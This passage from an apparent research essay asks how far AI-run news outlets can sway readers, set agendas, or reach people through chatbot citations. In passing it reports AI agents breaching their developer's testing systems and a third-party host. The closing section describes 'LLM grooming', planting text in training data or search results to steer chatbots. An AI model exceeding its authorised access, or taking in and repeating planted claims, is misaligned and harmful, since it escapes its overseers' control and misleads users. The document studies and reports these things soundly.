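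The models did better on the deeper rewriting, which had a real effect. They generally predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but all six overestimated how much the rewriting reduced perceived bias. Three also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. The models predicted the largest effects among people who identified strongly with their political side, but the effects were largest among people with little trust in the media.

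A model's estimates can correlate highly with the real effects and still exaggerate them. If a model tripled the size of every effect, the correlation would still be perfect. An owner might therefore be able to use simulated readers to choose between a strong message and a weak one, but not to find out whether either would change many minds.

Measuring effects in standard deviations can make the exaggeration worse. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulated answers varied less than real ones. If the spread is half what it should be, a shift of the same number of points looks twice as large in standard deviations. The results also depend on choices made by whoever runs the simulation, which according to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) include the wording of the prompt and the order of the answer options.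 A researcher who tries several setups could end up choosing the one that gives the expected result.

### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation for the gap between the experiments' results is that their questions were about different things. The table leaves out the simulated readers and lists the questions most closely related to the article's text first.

| Experiment | What readers saw | What the question measured | Effect |
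|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | A true or a false crime story | Knowledge of the fact in the story | 33.3 points (about 0.70 SD) |
| *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* | GPT-3 propaganda or nothing | Agreement with the article's claim | 19.1 points (about 0.44 SD) |
| Shu and colleagues | A GPT-4o or a Wikipedia summary | Opinion on a related issue | 0.13 to 0.28 SD |
| Anand and colleagues | A true or a false story | Attitudes and policy preferences | About zero |

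An article would normally shift a policy preference less than it shifts views about the claim it makes, because the preference also depends on many other things. Suppose water makes up a fifth of a resident's overall judgment of the data center, and the other considerations are unrelated to it. An article that shifts views about water by 0.4 SD would then shift the overall judgment by only about 0.1 SD. Most of the experiments were too small to detect a shift of that size reliably.

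Familiarity may explain some of the rest. Most Germans have heard a great deal about crime and unemployment, so one more figure adds little to what they already think. Hardly anyone has a view of the Seattle general strike, so readers have nothing to compare the account with. However, the opinions that changed in that experiment were about strikes and school curricula. Reading about an unfamiliar event can apparently change people's views on familiar subjects like these, at least for a few minutes.

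Two studies of conversation and writing with AI also suggest that people are easier to sway on less familiar topics. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer, but less persuasive for false claims when people were already confident in the truth. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with reading an expert's text on the same topic, this shifted attitudes by 0.16 SD on science funding and 0.54 SD on satellite cybersecurity. Most people have probably thought less about satellite cybersecurity, which may explain the larger shift, but the two topics differ in other ways. Writing a story also takes far more involvement than reading the news.

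Political commitments could have a similar effect to familiarity. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labeling an article on universal basic income as AI-generated reduced interest in the policy but not support for it. They suggest that support reflects stable political leanings, which a single reading is unlikely to change. Such leanings are less of an obstacle to persuasion in the data center vote, unless the national parties take sides on it.

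All of these experiments questioned people soon after they had read the text, so it is harder to assess how the effects change over time. The large effects on knowledge and agreement might fade within days. The missing effects on attitudes might also appear later, since someone who learns that crime is falling may need time to feel safer at night. The results could also differ partly because participants at Focus Online saw only the top of a page before the questions appeared, while those in the history experiment read two full summaries.

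### What would settle the question

A better experiment would hold the facts constant and vary the slant. For example, a current model could write three articles about a proposed data center, one favorable, one critical and one balanced, all with the same figures for water, jobs and tax. Independent raters would check that the articles differed only in emphasis. Three groups would then each read a different article, while a fourth read about something unrelated. All four groups would answer questions about the facts, the main claim, their opinion of data centers and whether the council should grant the permit. They would answer the same questions again some weeks later.

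To test the role of familiarity, the researchers would need to do the same for an issue on which most people already have firm views. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the effects on the two issues takes about twice as many per group, or roughly 25,000 across all eight groups.

Asking for people's views both before and after they read would reduce that number. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, the study needs only a little over a third as many people. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used this design with 7,996 readers, who also read an off-topic paragraph as a control. The drawback is that people who have just stated a view may feel obliged to stick to it.

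If slant changed readers' views on the permit but not on the familiar issue, an AI-run outlet would be more useful to the data center company than to a presidential campaign. If readers accepted the article's claims but didn't change their views on the permit, the company would gain little from a single story.

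## Whether weeks of ordinary exposure add up

One story may gain the data center company little, but a resident who signs up for its site's newsletter could read fifty before the vote. Even unremarkable articles could change regular readers' views if each had a small effect that lasted, but if the effects faded between issues, fifty stories would change a reader's views about as much as one.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigned people to read an AI-run news outlet for several weeks, let alone one that varied the outlet's editorial stance to see whether readers' views changed with it.

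Experiments of this kind are rare even for ordinary news. Anand and colleagues explain that news organizations do not randomize what they publish, researchers cannot control it, and editors will not print false stories for a study. Most of these obstacles disappear at an AI-run outlet. Its owner could have the agents write a favorable and a critical version of each day's news, both accurate, and send each to a random half of the subscribers. An owner could also run such an experiment to learn what persuades readers and never publish the results. But most AI-run outlets probably have too few readers for an experiment to detect a small effect.

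The available evidence therefore comes from studies of chatbots, social media feeds, newspapers and cable television, each of which only partly resembles an AI-run outlet.

### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

Kalla's experiment on stealth persuasion is the closest in several respects, because it combined AI, a long period and persuasion that nobody had asked for. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

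Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the quiet argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The smaller estimate is fairly imprecise. If the groups were the same size and people's answers before and after correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 SD either way. The quiet chatbot's true effect could then be zero or as high as about 0.08 SD, which is still less than a quarter of the effect of one open conversation.

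Much of the gap probably comes from how often people encountered the argument. Everyone in the open conversation encountered the policy, but users of the quiet chatbot heard the case for it only if they raised the subject. An average shift of 0.034 SD could mean that every user moved by that amount, or that a tenth of them discussed the policy and moved by 0.34 SD while the rest did not move.

If the chatbot failed mainly because the data center seldom came up, an outlet could do better, because it can put the subject in a headline every morning. But if it failed because people resist or ignore an argument slipped into something else, an outlet that slants routine news would face the same difficulty.

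Timing probably contributed too. The open conversation came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had little time to fade, while some of the quiet chatbot's arguments were already weeks old.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which Kalla co-wrote, reports one such experiment. Participants recruited online talked with a chatbot about immigration or the minimum wage for up to 500 seconds and gave their views immediately afterwards. Under those conditions, the chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Eight days before those results appeared, Tadepalli argued that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real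 world.

An outlet cannot force anyone to read it either, so Kalla's conclusion largely applies to news. But a 1-point shift could decide a very close vote in a small town.

### Why a conversation persuades more than an article

Some of the highest estimates of AI's persuasive power come from the contests with champion debaters and professional canvassers described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

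The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. These sessions did not significantly improve their results. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages had a much larger effect.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
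|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | |

The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suspect that the volume of information matters more than its accuracy, although a correlation between group averages cannot prove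 it.

An article could also contain 37 claims, but every reader would get the same ones. In a conversation, a resident who worries about water but not taxes can say so, and the AI can use its remaining messages to discuss water. The resident also has to read each reply to answer it, whereas a newspaper reader can stop after the headline. An AI that writes nearly 300 words a message over six or seven exchanges supplies almost 2,000 words of argument, more than most news stories contain.

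These advantages are real but may be smaller than they seem. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message, a gap of 2.9 points for one model and 3.6 for another. Those figures imply that a static message moved opinions by about 7 points, so giving up the conversation reduces the effect by roughly a third.

A loss of a third cannot explain a tenfold gap like the one in Kalla's experiment. Differences in how much attention people paid to the subject more likely explain most of it. The participants in Hackenburg's experiments had agreed to discuss politics and were paid for it, and the researchers note that 14 minutes of sustained engagement would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. A resident looking at the site might spend thirty seconds reading about the data center.

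### How much survives between visits

Whether an outlet's effects build up depends on how quickly each one fades. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with one model remained after a month. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about a fifth of what was left would disappear each week.

Suppose a week of reading the site moves a resident by 0.02 SD. If nothing faded, eight weeks would move the resident by 0.16 SD. If a fifth of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total is only 0.08 SD after eight weeks and never exceeds 0.10 SD, because the weekly loss eventually cancels the weekly gain. Continued reading could therefore produce up to five times the weekly effect, but that effect would soon fade if the resident stopped.

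Effects may not fade at a constant rate, however. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An effect that shrank by a fifth every week would have almost disappeared by then, so a small part of a change in opinion may last much longer than the rest.

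If 14% of each week's 0.02 SD were permanent, a year of reading would leave a lasting shift of about 0.15 SD. That is probably too high, because it assumes the last story of the year persuades as well as the first. A regular reader will have seen most of the arguments within a month or two. The 14% estimate is also uncertain, since the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the researchers had not planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments.

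Effects on behavior may not last. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with the canvassers. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations. If a site is trying to influence a vote, the stories it publishes in the last few weeks before the vote may therefore matter most.

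### Changing which posts people see

An outlet's agents also influence readers by choosing what to cover, and an experiment on the social media platform X measured the effects of a change in selection. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered and hid some of those posts and added others from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers wrote no posts, so the two groups differed only in which posts X showed them and in what order.

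About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished the study had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Switching them to the algorithmic feed changed some of their opinions, but switching the other users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change theirs.

| Opinion | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
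| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Does not view Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policies and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21 SD. It did not affect which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

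Conservative posts were only modestly more common in the algorithmic feed (17.1%) than in the chronological one (14.6%). But people who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, if everyone had used the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched than for those who never had. An algorithm that introduces someone to a new source could therefore keep influencing that person after they turn it off.

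Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why earlier research on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. The experiment turned the algorithm off for people who already had it. If they had already followed the accounts it recommended, much of its influence would have remained.

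This explanation is plausible but unproven. People on X have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the two groups may also have differed in personality. The studies also covered different platforms and years. However, another experiment on X suggests that a strong enough change in which posts people see can affect even their feelings toward the other party. Researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. According to EurekAlert!, which distributes research news, the effect was comparable to about three years of change in how warmly Americans feel toward the opposing party, though nobody knows whether it lasted.

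The X results give some support to the idea that an outlet can shift opinions just by choosing which stories to run. But X determines much of what its users see, whereas an AI-run outlet would be one account among the hundreds a person might follow. The algorithm also showed posts from news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, so an outlet that depended on X for readers would be at a disadvantage.

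The finding that applies best here is that gaining a new source has a lasting effect. A resident who signs up for the site's newsletter during an argument about the data center may still receive it a year later, when the council is debating something else. The people most affected would probably be those already inclined to agree. On X, the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, although the experiment was too small to test this reliably.

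### Newspapers and cable channels

Research on human-run media comes closer to measuring the effect of a whole outlet with a consistent slant. For *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan randomly assigned people to receive a free subscription to the liberal-leaning Washington Post, one to the conservative Washington Times, or neither before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. The sample covered 3,347 households in one county, according to IPA's *Effect of Media on Voting Behavior and Political Opinions*.

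Gerber and colleagues detected no effect of either newspaper on political knowledge or stated opinions. But people who received one were 7.2 percentage points more likely to vote for the Democratic candidate, and the increase was similar for both papers, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials. J-PAL suggests that the Republican president's falling popularity may have been responsible, because readers of either paper would have seen the same bad news. The Democratic candidate's fairly conservative positions may also have contributed.

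J-PAL takes this as a sign that exposure to news mattered more than slant. The experiment was probably too small to show that slant had no effect. Even if every household had answered the survey and the three groups were equal in size, the comparison between the two papers would have had a margin of error of about 4 points. The researchers could therefore have missed a 3-point difference between the Post's and the Times's effects on support for the Democrat.

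Of existing experiments, this one is closest in design to a test of an AI-run outlet, because people received the whole newspaper at home and read as much or as little as they liked. The main difference is that both papers had large staffs and established names. The result also suggests that an outlet's influence can depend on events its owner does not control. If the company's site covered the data center thoroughly during a drought, even favorable coverage might reduce support for the project by reminding readers how much water it needs.

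Cable companies added Fox News in some places earlier than in others, and the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan used those differences to estimate how the arrival of a new partisan outlet affected voting between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid to Watch* puts the Republican gain at about 0.3% of the popular vote. If a tenth of voters had watched the channel, the gain among its viewers would have been about 3 percentage points.

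An unknown website would struggle to match Fox News's influence. The channel came in a TV package that people already paid for, on televisions they already watched, and it had up to four years to affect their votes. An AI-run site would have a similar advantage only if a dominant chatbot or news app carried its stories by default.

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla ran the most intensive of these experiments. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers (Fortune, 2022), who typically watched the channel for about 14 hours a week. About 92% called themselves Republicans. The researchers paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and quizzed them regularly on what they had seen (Columbia Journalism Review). These participants watched nearly six hours of CNN a week for more than three weeks.

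At the time, CNN mostly covered Covid and the integrity of the election, while Fox News mostly covered race and protests. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel chooses which facts to report according to whether they help its side. Watching CNN had large effects on participants' factual beliefs. It also affected their attitudes, their overall political views and which issues they considered important, according to EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers.

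The viewers moved toward CNN's side, which is good evidence that people do not simply reject opposing news. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published study, explains that theories of motivated reasoning predict that unwelcome information can make people cling harder to their views. Selective coverage may work partly because the audience does not know what it is missing, and an AI-run outlet could leave things out just as easily.

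A new website is unlikely to have an effect of the same size, because the participants watched around 20 hours of CNN and had a financial reason to pay attention. A resident who reads five three-minute stories a week on the data center site would need about a year and a half to reach 20 hours. Watching CNN also replaced some of what participants had watched before, while a new website would mostly add to a person's existing news.

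Together, the results make a shift of a few hundredths of an SD among an unknown outlet's regular readers more plausible than one of a few tenths. This is a rough guess, because Anand and colleagues describe research on human media as collectively inconsistent, with some studies finding effects on knowledge or votes and others finding none. It also assumes that other outlets cover the same subjects. If the data center site were the only publication reporting on the project, its readers would have no other coverage to compare it with, and the CNN experiment might be a better guide than the chatbot one.

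### An experiment on a live outlet

Researchers could use an AI-run newsletter to measure reach and slant separately. They could first offer it to randomly chosen households and count how many signed up and opened it. They could then randomly assign subscribers to a favorable, critical or balanced edition, or to one that left the project out. The last edition would show what happens when an outlet ignores an issue.

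The experiment needs far fewer people if researchers assign the editions only after people have signed up. If they instead compared everyone who was offered the newsletter, and only a fifth of them read it, the average effect would be a fifth of the effect on readers. Detecting it would take 25 times as many people.

Subscribers would complete a survey before the first issue, after one, four and twelve weeks, and two months after delivery stopped. A shift that grew from the first week to the twelfth would be evidence of accumulation, and the last survey would show how much remained. The questions would cover what subscribers knew about the project, how much they supported it, how important they thought it was and how they intended to vote. The newsletter's software could also record which stories each person opened, although readers who opened more stories would differ from the rest in other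 ways.

Smaller effects take more subscribers to detect. If answers before and after correlate at 0.8, detecting an effect as large as the one on X would take about 400 people per edition, or 1,600 in all, which a small outlet might manage. Detecting one as small as the quiet chatbot's would take about 4,900 per edition, or nearly 20,000 in all. The town has only 10,000 voters, so researchers would need to run the newsletter in many towns with similar disputes. They could then also give whole towns the same edition and check whether subscribers pass its influence on to their neighbors.

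The harder problem is ethical, because slanted coverage before a real vote might change the result. Researchers could choose a dispute that nobody will vote on soon and explain the different editions to subscribers afterwards. But people may care less about such a dispute and read less about it.

Producing the coverage would cost far less than paying people to take the surveys. Ten stories a week, each in three versions, comes to 360 articles over twelve weeks, or about $1,800 at RuntimeWire's software cost. Paying 20,000 people $2 for each of five surveys would cost $200,000.

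## Whether an outlet with few readers can set the agenda

A site with a few hundred subscribers could still influence what a town talks about if other people pass its stories on. A reporter might follow up its article on the data center, or a chatbot might use the article to answer a resident who has never heard of the site. Agenda-setting may also be easier than persuasion, because residents need only come to see the data center as important, whichever side they take. The company might instead want to draw attention away from the data center, and could do so by filling its site with stories about the schools.

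### Coverage and priorities

Research on agenda-setting began with large news organizations. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw compared news coverage of the 1968 US presidential campaign with the concerns of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked the voters which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and measured how heavily nine newspapers, magazines and television newscasts covered each issue. Across five broad issues, such as foreign policy and civil rights, the correlation between emphasis in the news and emphasis among the voters was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

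That number is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on five totals rather than on 100 individual people. The voters who worried about foreign policy may not have been the ones who read about it. Journalists may also have been following the public's concerns, or both groups may have been reacting to the Vietnam War. Since the main news organizations broadly agreed on what mattered, the study can't show what happens when one small outlet emphasizes something different.

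To test whether news coverage changes which problems viewers consider important, Iyengar and Kinder altered newscasts in experiments they describe in *News That Matters* (1987). In two early experiments, run with Mark Peters, a few dozen residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched a recording of the previous evening's network newscast on four consecutive days. The researchers had secretly inserted older stories about a chosen problem. Defense rose from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems among viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defense, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw extra stories about it. Extra stories about inflation made no clear difference, probably because viewers already considered it very serious.

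These experiments are good evidence that coverage can change people's priorities, at least until the day after the last newscast, when the researchers questioned the viewers. But the researchers paid the viewers to watch, and the viewers believed they were seeing a national network's ordinary news. The X feed experiment, which raised the priority people gave to Republican issues by 4.7 points, also took place on a site where people already went for news. An unknown website would have to attract readers before it could change their priorities.

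### Small outlets acting together

The best evidence about small outlets comes from King, Schneer and White's 2017 paper in *Science*, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. The researchers persuaded 48 mostly small American media outlets to let them randomize when some articles appeared. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or jobs. The researchers chose two weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject, tossed a coin to decide which week the articles would run, and used the other week as the comparison.

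The articles led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area over a week, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. This implies about 21,000 posts on an ordinary day and an increase of about 9% over the week. The increase was similar among different groups of users. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took.

A 9% rise in national discussion is a lot for a handful of small publications. But people can post about immigration without considering it the country's most important problem, and King and colleagues did not survey the people who posted. Some of them may already have cared about the subject and found an occasion to mention it. The experiment also cannot separate the articles' own readers from people who joined in after someone else shared the story.

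An owner of five AI-run sites could easily copy the method. King and colleagues spent years winning the cooperation of editors who guard their independence, whereas the owner could assign every site the same subject for the same week with one instruction. The audience would be harder to copy. The outlets in the experiment were small, but their readers trusted them enough to share their articles. Articles on five sites without such readers would probably prompt very few posts.

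The experiment also took place in quiet weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether small outlets can compete with a major event. This limitation may not matter much for the data center company, since most weeks in a small town are quiet.

### Stories that other journalists pick up

An outlet without an audience can reach other outlets' readers by giving their journalists something to report. RuntimeWire came close to doing this in August 2026, when two OpenAI researchers disclosed a security breach at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into part of the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), on May 26 an internal research model first exploited a flaw in a file repository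 connected to the testing environment.

Merket was not at the conference. Gizmodo reports that he saw a photo that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had posted on X, showing a QR code for the talk's live captions. He captured the transcript and gave it to his agents before the talk ended. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) quotes WIRED's account that RuntimeWire published about six minutes after Merket sent the transcript, and more than three hours before WIRED, which was itself among the quickest to cover the story.

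RuntimeWire was impressively fast, but it probably didn't change what the technology press covered. Merket told WIRED he was hurrying because he knew there were reporters in the audience. WIRED and Axios would almost certainly have run the story anyway, so RuntimeWire only changed when some people learned of the disclosure. A three-hour lead matters to traders and rival editors, but it's unlikely to affect what the public considers important a week later.

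The scoop did put a different subject on the agenda, as WIRED, Gizmodo and Ingram all wrote about an AI newsroom beating human reporters. Their coverage gave RuntimeWire far more attention than its own readership would suggest. The site said its articles were read about 118,000 times in a month, or roughly 185 times per article at its usual output. But this attention depends on novelty and will shrink as more AI-run outlets get scoops.

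The Black Hat story was about to reach dozens of reporters in the same room, so a stronger test would be a true story that no human reporter was pursuing. If an AI-run site found a water permit for the data center in a public database and the regional newspaper then investigated it, the site would have changed the newspaper's agenda.

A false story can spread the same way. In *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, the technology writer Ben Werdmuller passed on an article from a site called The Editorial. It described a conservative would-be media magnate who bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced much of their staff with AI and drove them out of business. It included vivid details, such as a retired teacher in a town of 1,800 people who supposedly printed a newsletter on her home laser printer for 73 subscribers and lost money on every issue.

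Werdmuller withdrew the story after a reader, Damon Kiesow, alerted him to the problem. Some of the newspapers that had supposedly closed appeared to still exist, and it was doubtful that The Editorial's journalists were real people. Werdmuller concluded that the site seemed to be a fully AI-generated newsroom, but he did not know who ran it or why.

Werdmuller already cared about the subject of The Editorial's story. He had recently joined the board of Tiny News Collective, which supports people starting local news organizations, and the story illustrated the problem the group was set up to solve. An outlet that can produce a hundred such stories can reach a wider audience if just one of them interests someone with a following.

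Werdmuller's correction also shows why agenda-setting can outlast a retraction. He withdrew the claims about the Alabama newspapers but maintained that his points about local news were "real and important", and he left the original post up below the correction. Readers who accepted the correction would no longer believe that 47 newspapers had died, but they might still think more about the decline of local news than before. That decline is real, but a site that invented stories about accidents at data centers could draw attention to safety in the same way, and corrections might even add to that attention.

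One writer's mistake doesn't show how often this happens. Journalists who checked a story and rejected it would leave no public trace, so the known cases are all failures. Kiesow also caught the error, which is some evidence that a false story becomes harder to sustain as more people who know the subject see it.

### Chatbots as a second audience

Chatbots that search the web could bring an outlet's stories to far more people than one writer's newsletter could. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions that people had asked AI systems about politics, health and the environment. The tools surfaced AI-written sources 16% of the time.

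The four chatbots cited 26,266 different web pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed 3,056 of these pages, or 16%, as AI-written or likely so. The share of answers that cited at least one such page could be much higher, because answers with citations listed about nine sources on average. If each source had an independent 16% chance of being AI-written, about 79% of answers with nine sources would include at least one such page. AI-written pages probably cluster around certain subjects, which would lower that share.

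Pangram also misses some AI-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content, and it failed to flag about 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, and never mislabeled human writing, around 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written. Some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, though, so the miss rate is uncertain.

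Few of these pages came from outlets like RuntimeWire. They included Reddit posts, papers in a US government archive of medical research, pages from a United Nations climate program and some articles from established Indian newspapers. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not judge whether the pages were accurate. They measured how much AI-written text chatbots rely on, and the share of it that comes from AI-run news outlets is unknown.

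The chatbots searched widely, which is more encouraging for the owner of a small outlet. About 59% of the websites they cited appeared only once, and 97% of the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. *AI-powered search engines rely on “less popular” sources, researchers find* describes a similar pattern in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Of the sources in these summaries, 53% were not among the top ten ordinary links for the same query and 40% were not in the top hundred. An obscure outlet seems to be at less of a disadvantage with chatbots than with conventional search.

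Some owners have already built sites with chatbots in mind. Ben Torres Ezrick, who has held senior jobs at Google and the video platform Rumble, used teams of AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for a site called the Ballot Brief. In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) tested how much chatbots relied on it. They gave six companies' chatbots an address in each of about 3,100 US counties and asked for a guide to every race and to what the candidates said about the biggest issues. In the first round, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief more than any other source. The founder of a similar site, Smarter.Vote, told them that AI bots had cited it 1.7 million times, far more than the number of people who had visited it.

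The Ballot Brief is a reference site, not a news outlet, but it shows that one person with AI agents can reach many voters through chatbots. It also passed on mistakes, such as crediting Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, an error that Copilot repeated. Werdmuller (2026) objects in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* that one man controls the site, but Duncan and Schaul report errors and gaps in its profiles rather than a political slant.

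Partisan sites have had similar success. In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard published an audit in Politico Magazine, which Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning "pink slime" sites, which are partisan sites that pose as independent local news, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had recently covered. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and 7.7% cited no other source in the text. Only one answer noted that the source was partisan.

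The analysts built their questions around what the partisan sites had published, so the 48.2% is closer to a measure of how often chatbots cite such a site when it has covered the subject they are asked about. It is not the share of ordinary election answers that rely on partisan sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells labels that rate the reliability of news sources.

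How vulnerable a chatbot looks depends on what researchers count:

| Chatbot | AI-written share of its cited pages (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | Answers citing a partisan site (NewsGuard's analysts) | Answers citing the Ballot Brief (Duncan and Schaul) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 70.8% | 22% |
| Copilot | 27.8% | 54.2% | 75% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 41.7% | |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 54.2% | |

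ChatGPT cited the smallest proportion of AI-written pages but was the most likely to cite a partisan site. This may be partly because it listed nearly 15 sources per answer in the first study, about twice as many as Gemini or Perplexity, so any one site had more chances to appear. The partisan-site percentages are based on just 24 answers per chatbot, so modest differences between them mean little.

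Publishing more may help too. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, and NewsGuard's analysts suspect the gap comes more from how often the left-leaning sites publish than from any bias in the chatbots. If so, an AI-run outlet's ability to publish cheaply could help it more with chatbots than with people, who have no time to read the extra articles.

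A site may not need many articles if few others cover its subject. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarizes an NPR investigation of ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a close congressional race. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and linked to the Beacon. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

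An outlet that reaches people through chatbots can lose that audience quickly, because the AI companies control it. After Duncan and Schaul shared their results with OpenAI, the proportion of ChatGPT's answers citing the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4%. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites NPR investigated. But in the second round of tests, Anthropic's Claude, which had previously favored established voter guides, began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently. An outlet's owner can't count on any one chatbot, and fixing one doesn't protect people who use another.

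### The Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether propagandists can deliberately exploit this, and the dispute centers on the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a March 2025 NewsGuard report arguing that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than to sway people directly. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Lawfare argues more broadly that state-backed outlets imitating legitimate media often exist mainly to get false claims into AI models.

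Text from such a site can affect a chatbot in two ways. An AI company may include it in the data used to train the model, and it could then influence answers without anyone seeing where a claim came from. The chatbot may also find the text while searching the web for an answer, and can then cite the page. Researchers call deliberately planting text for either purpose "LLM grooming", after large language models.

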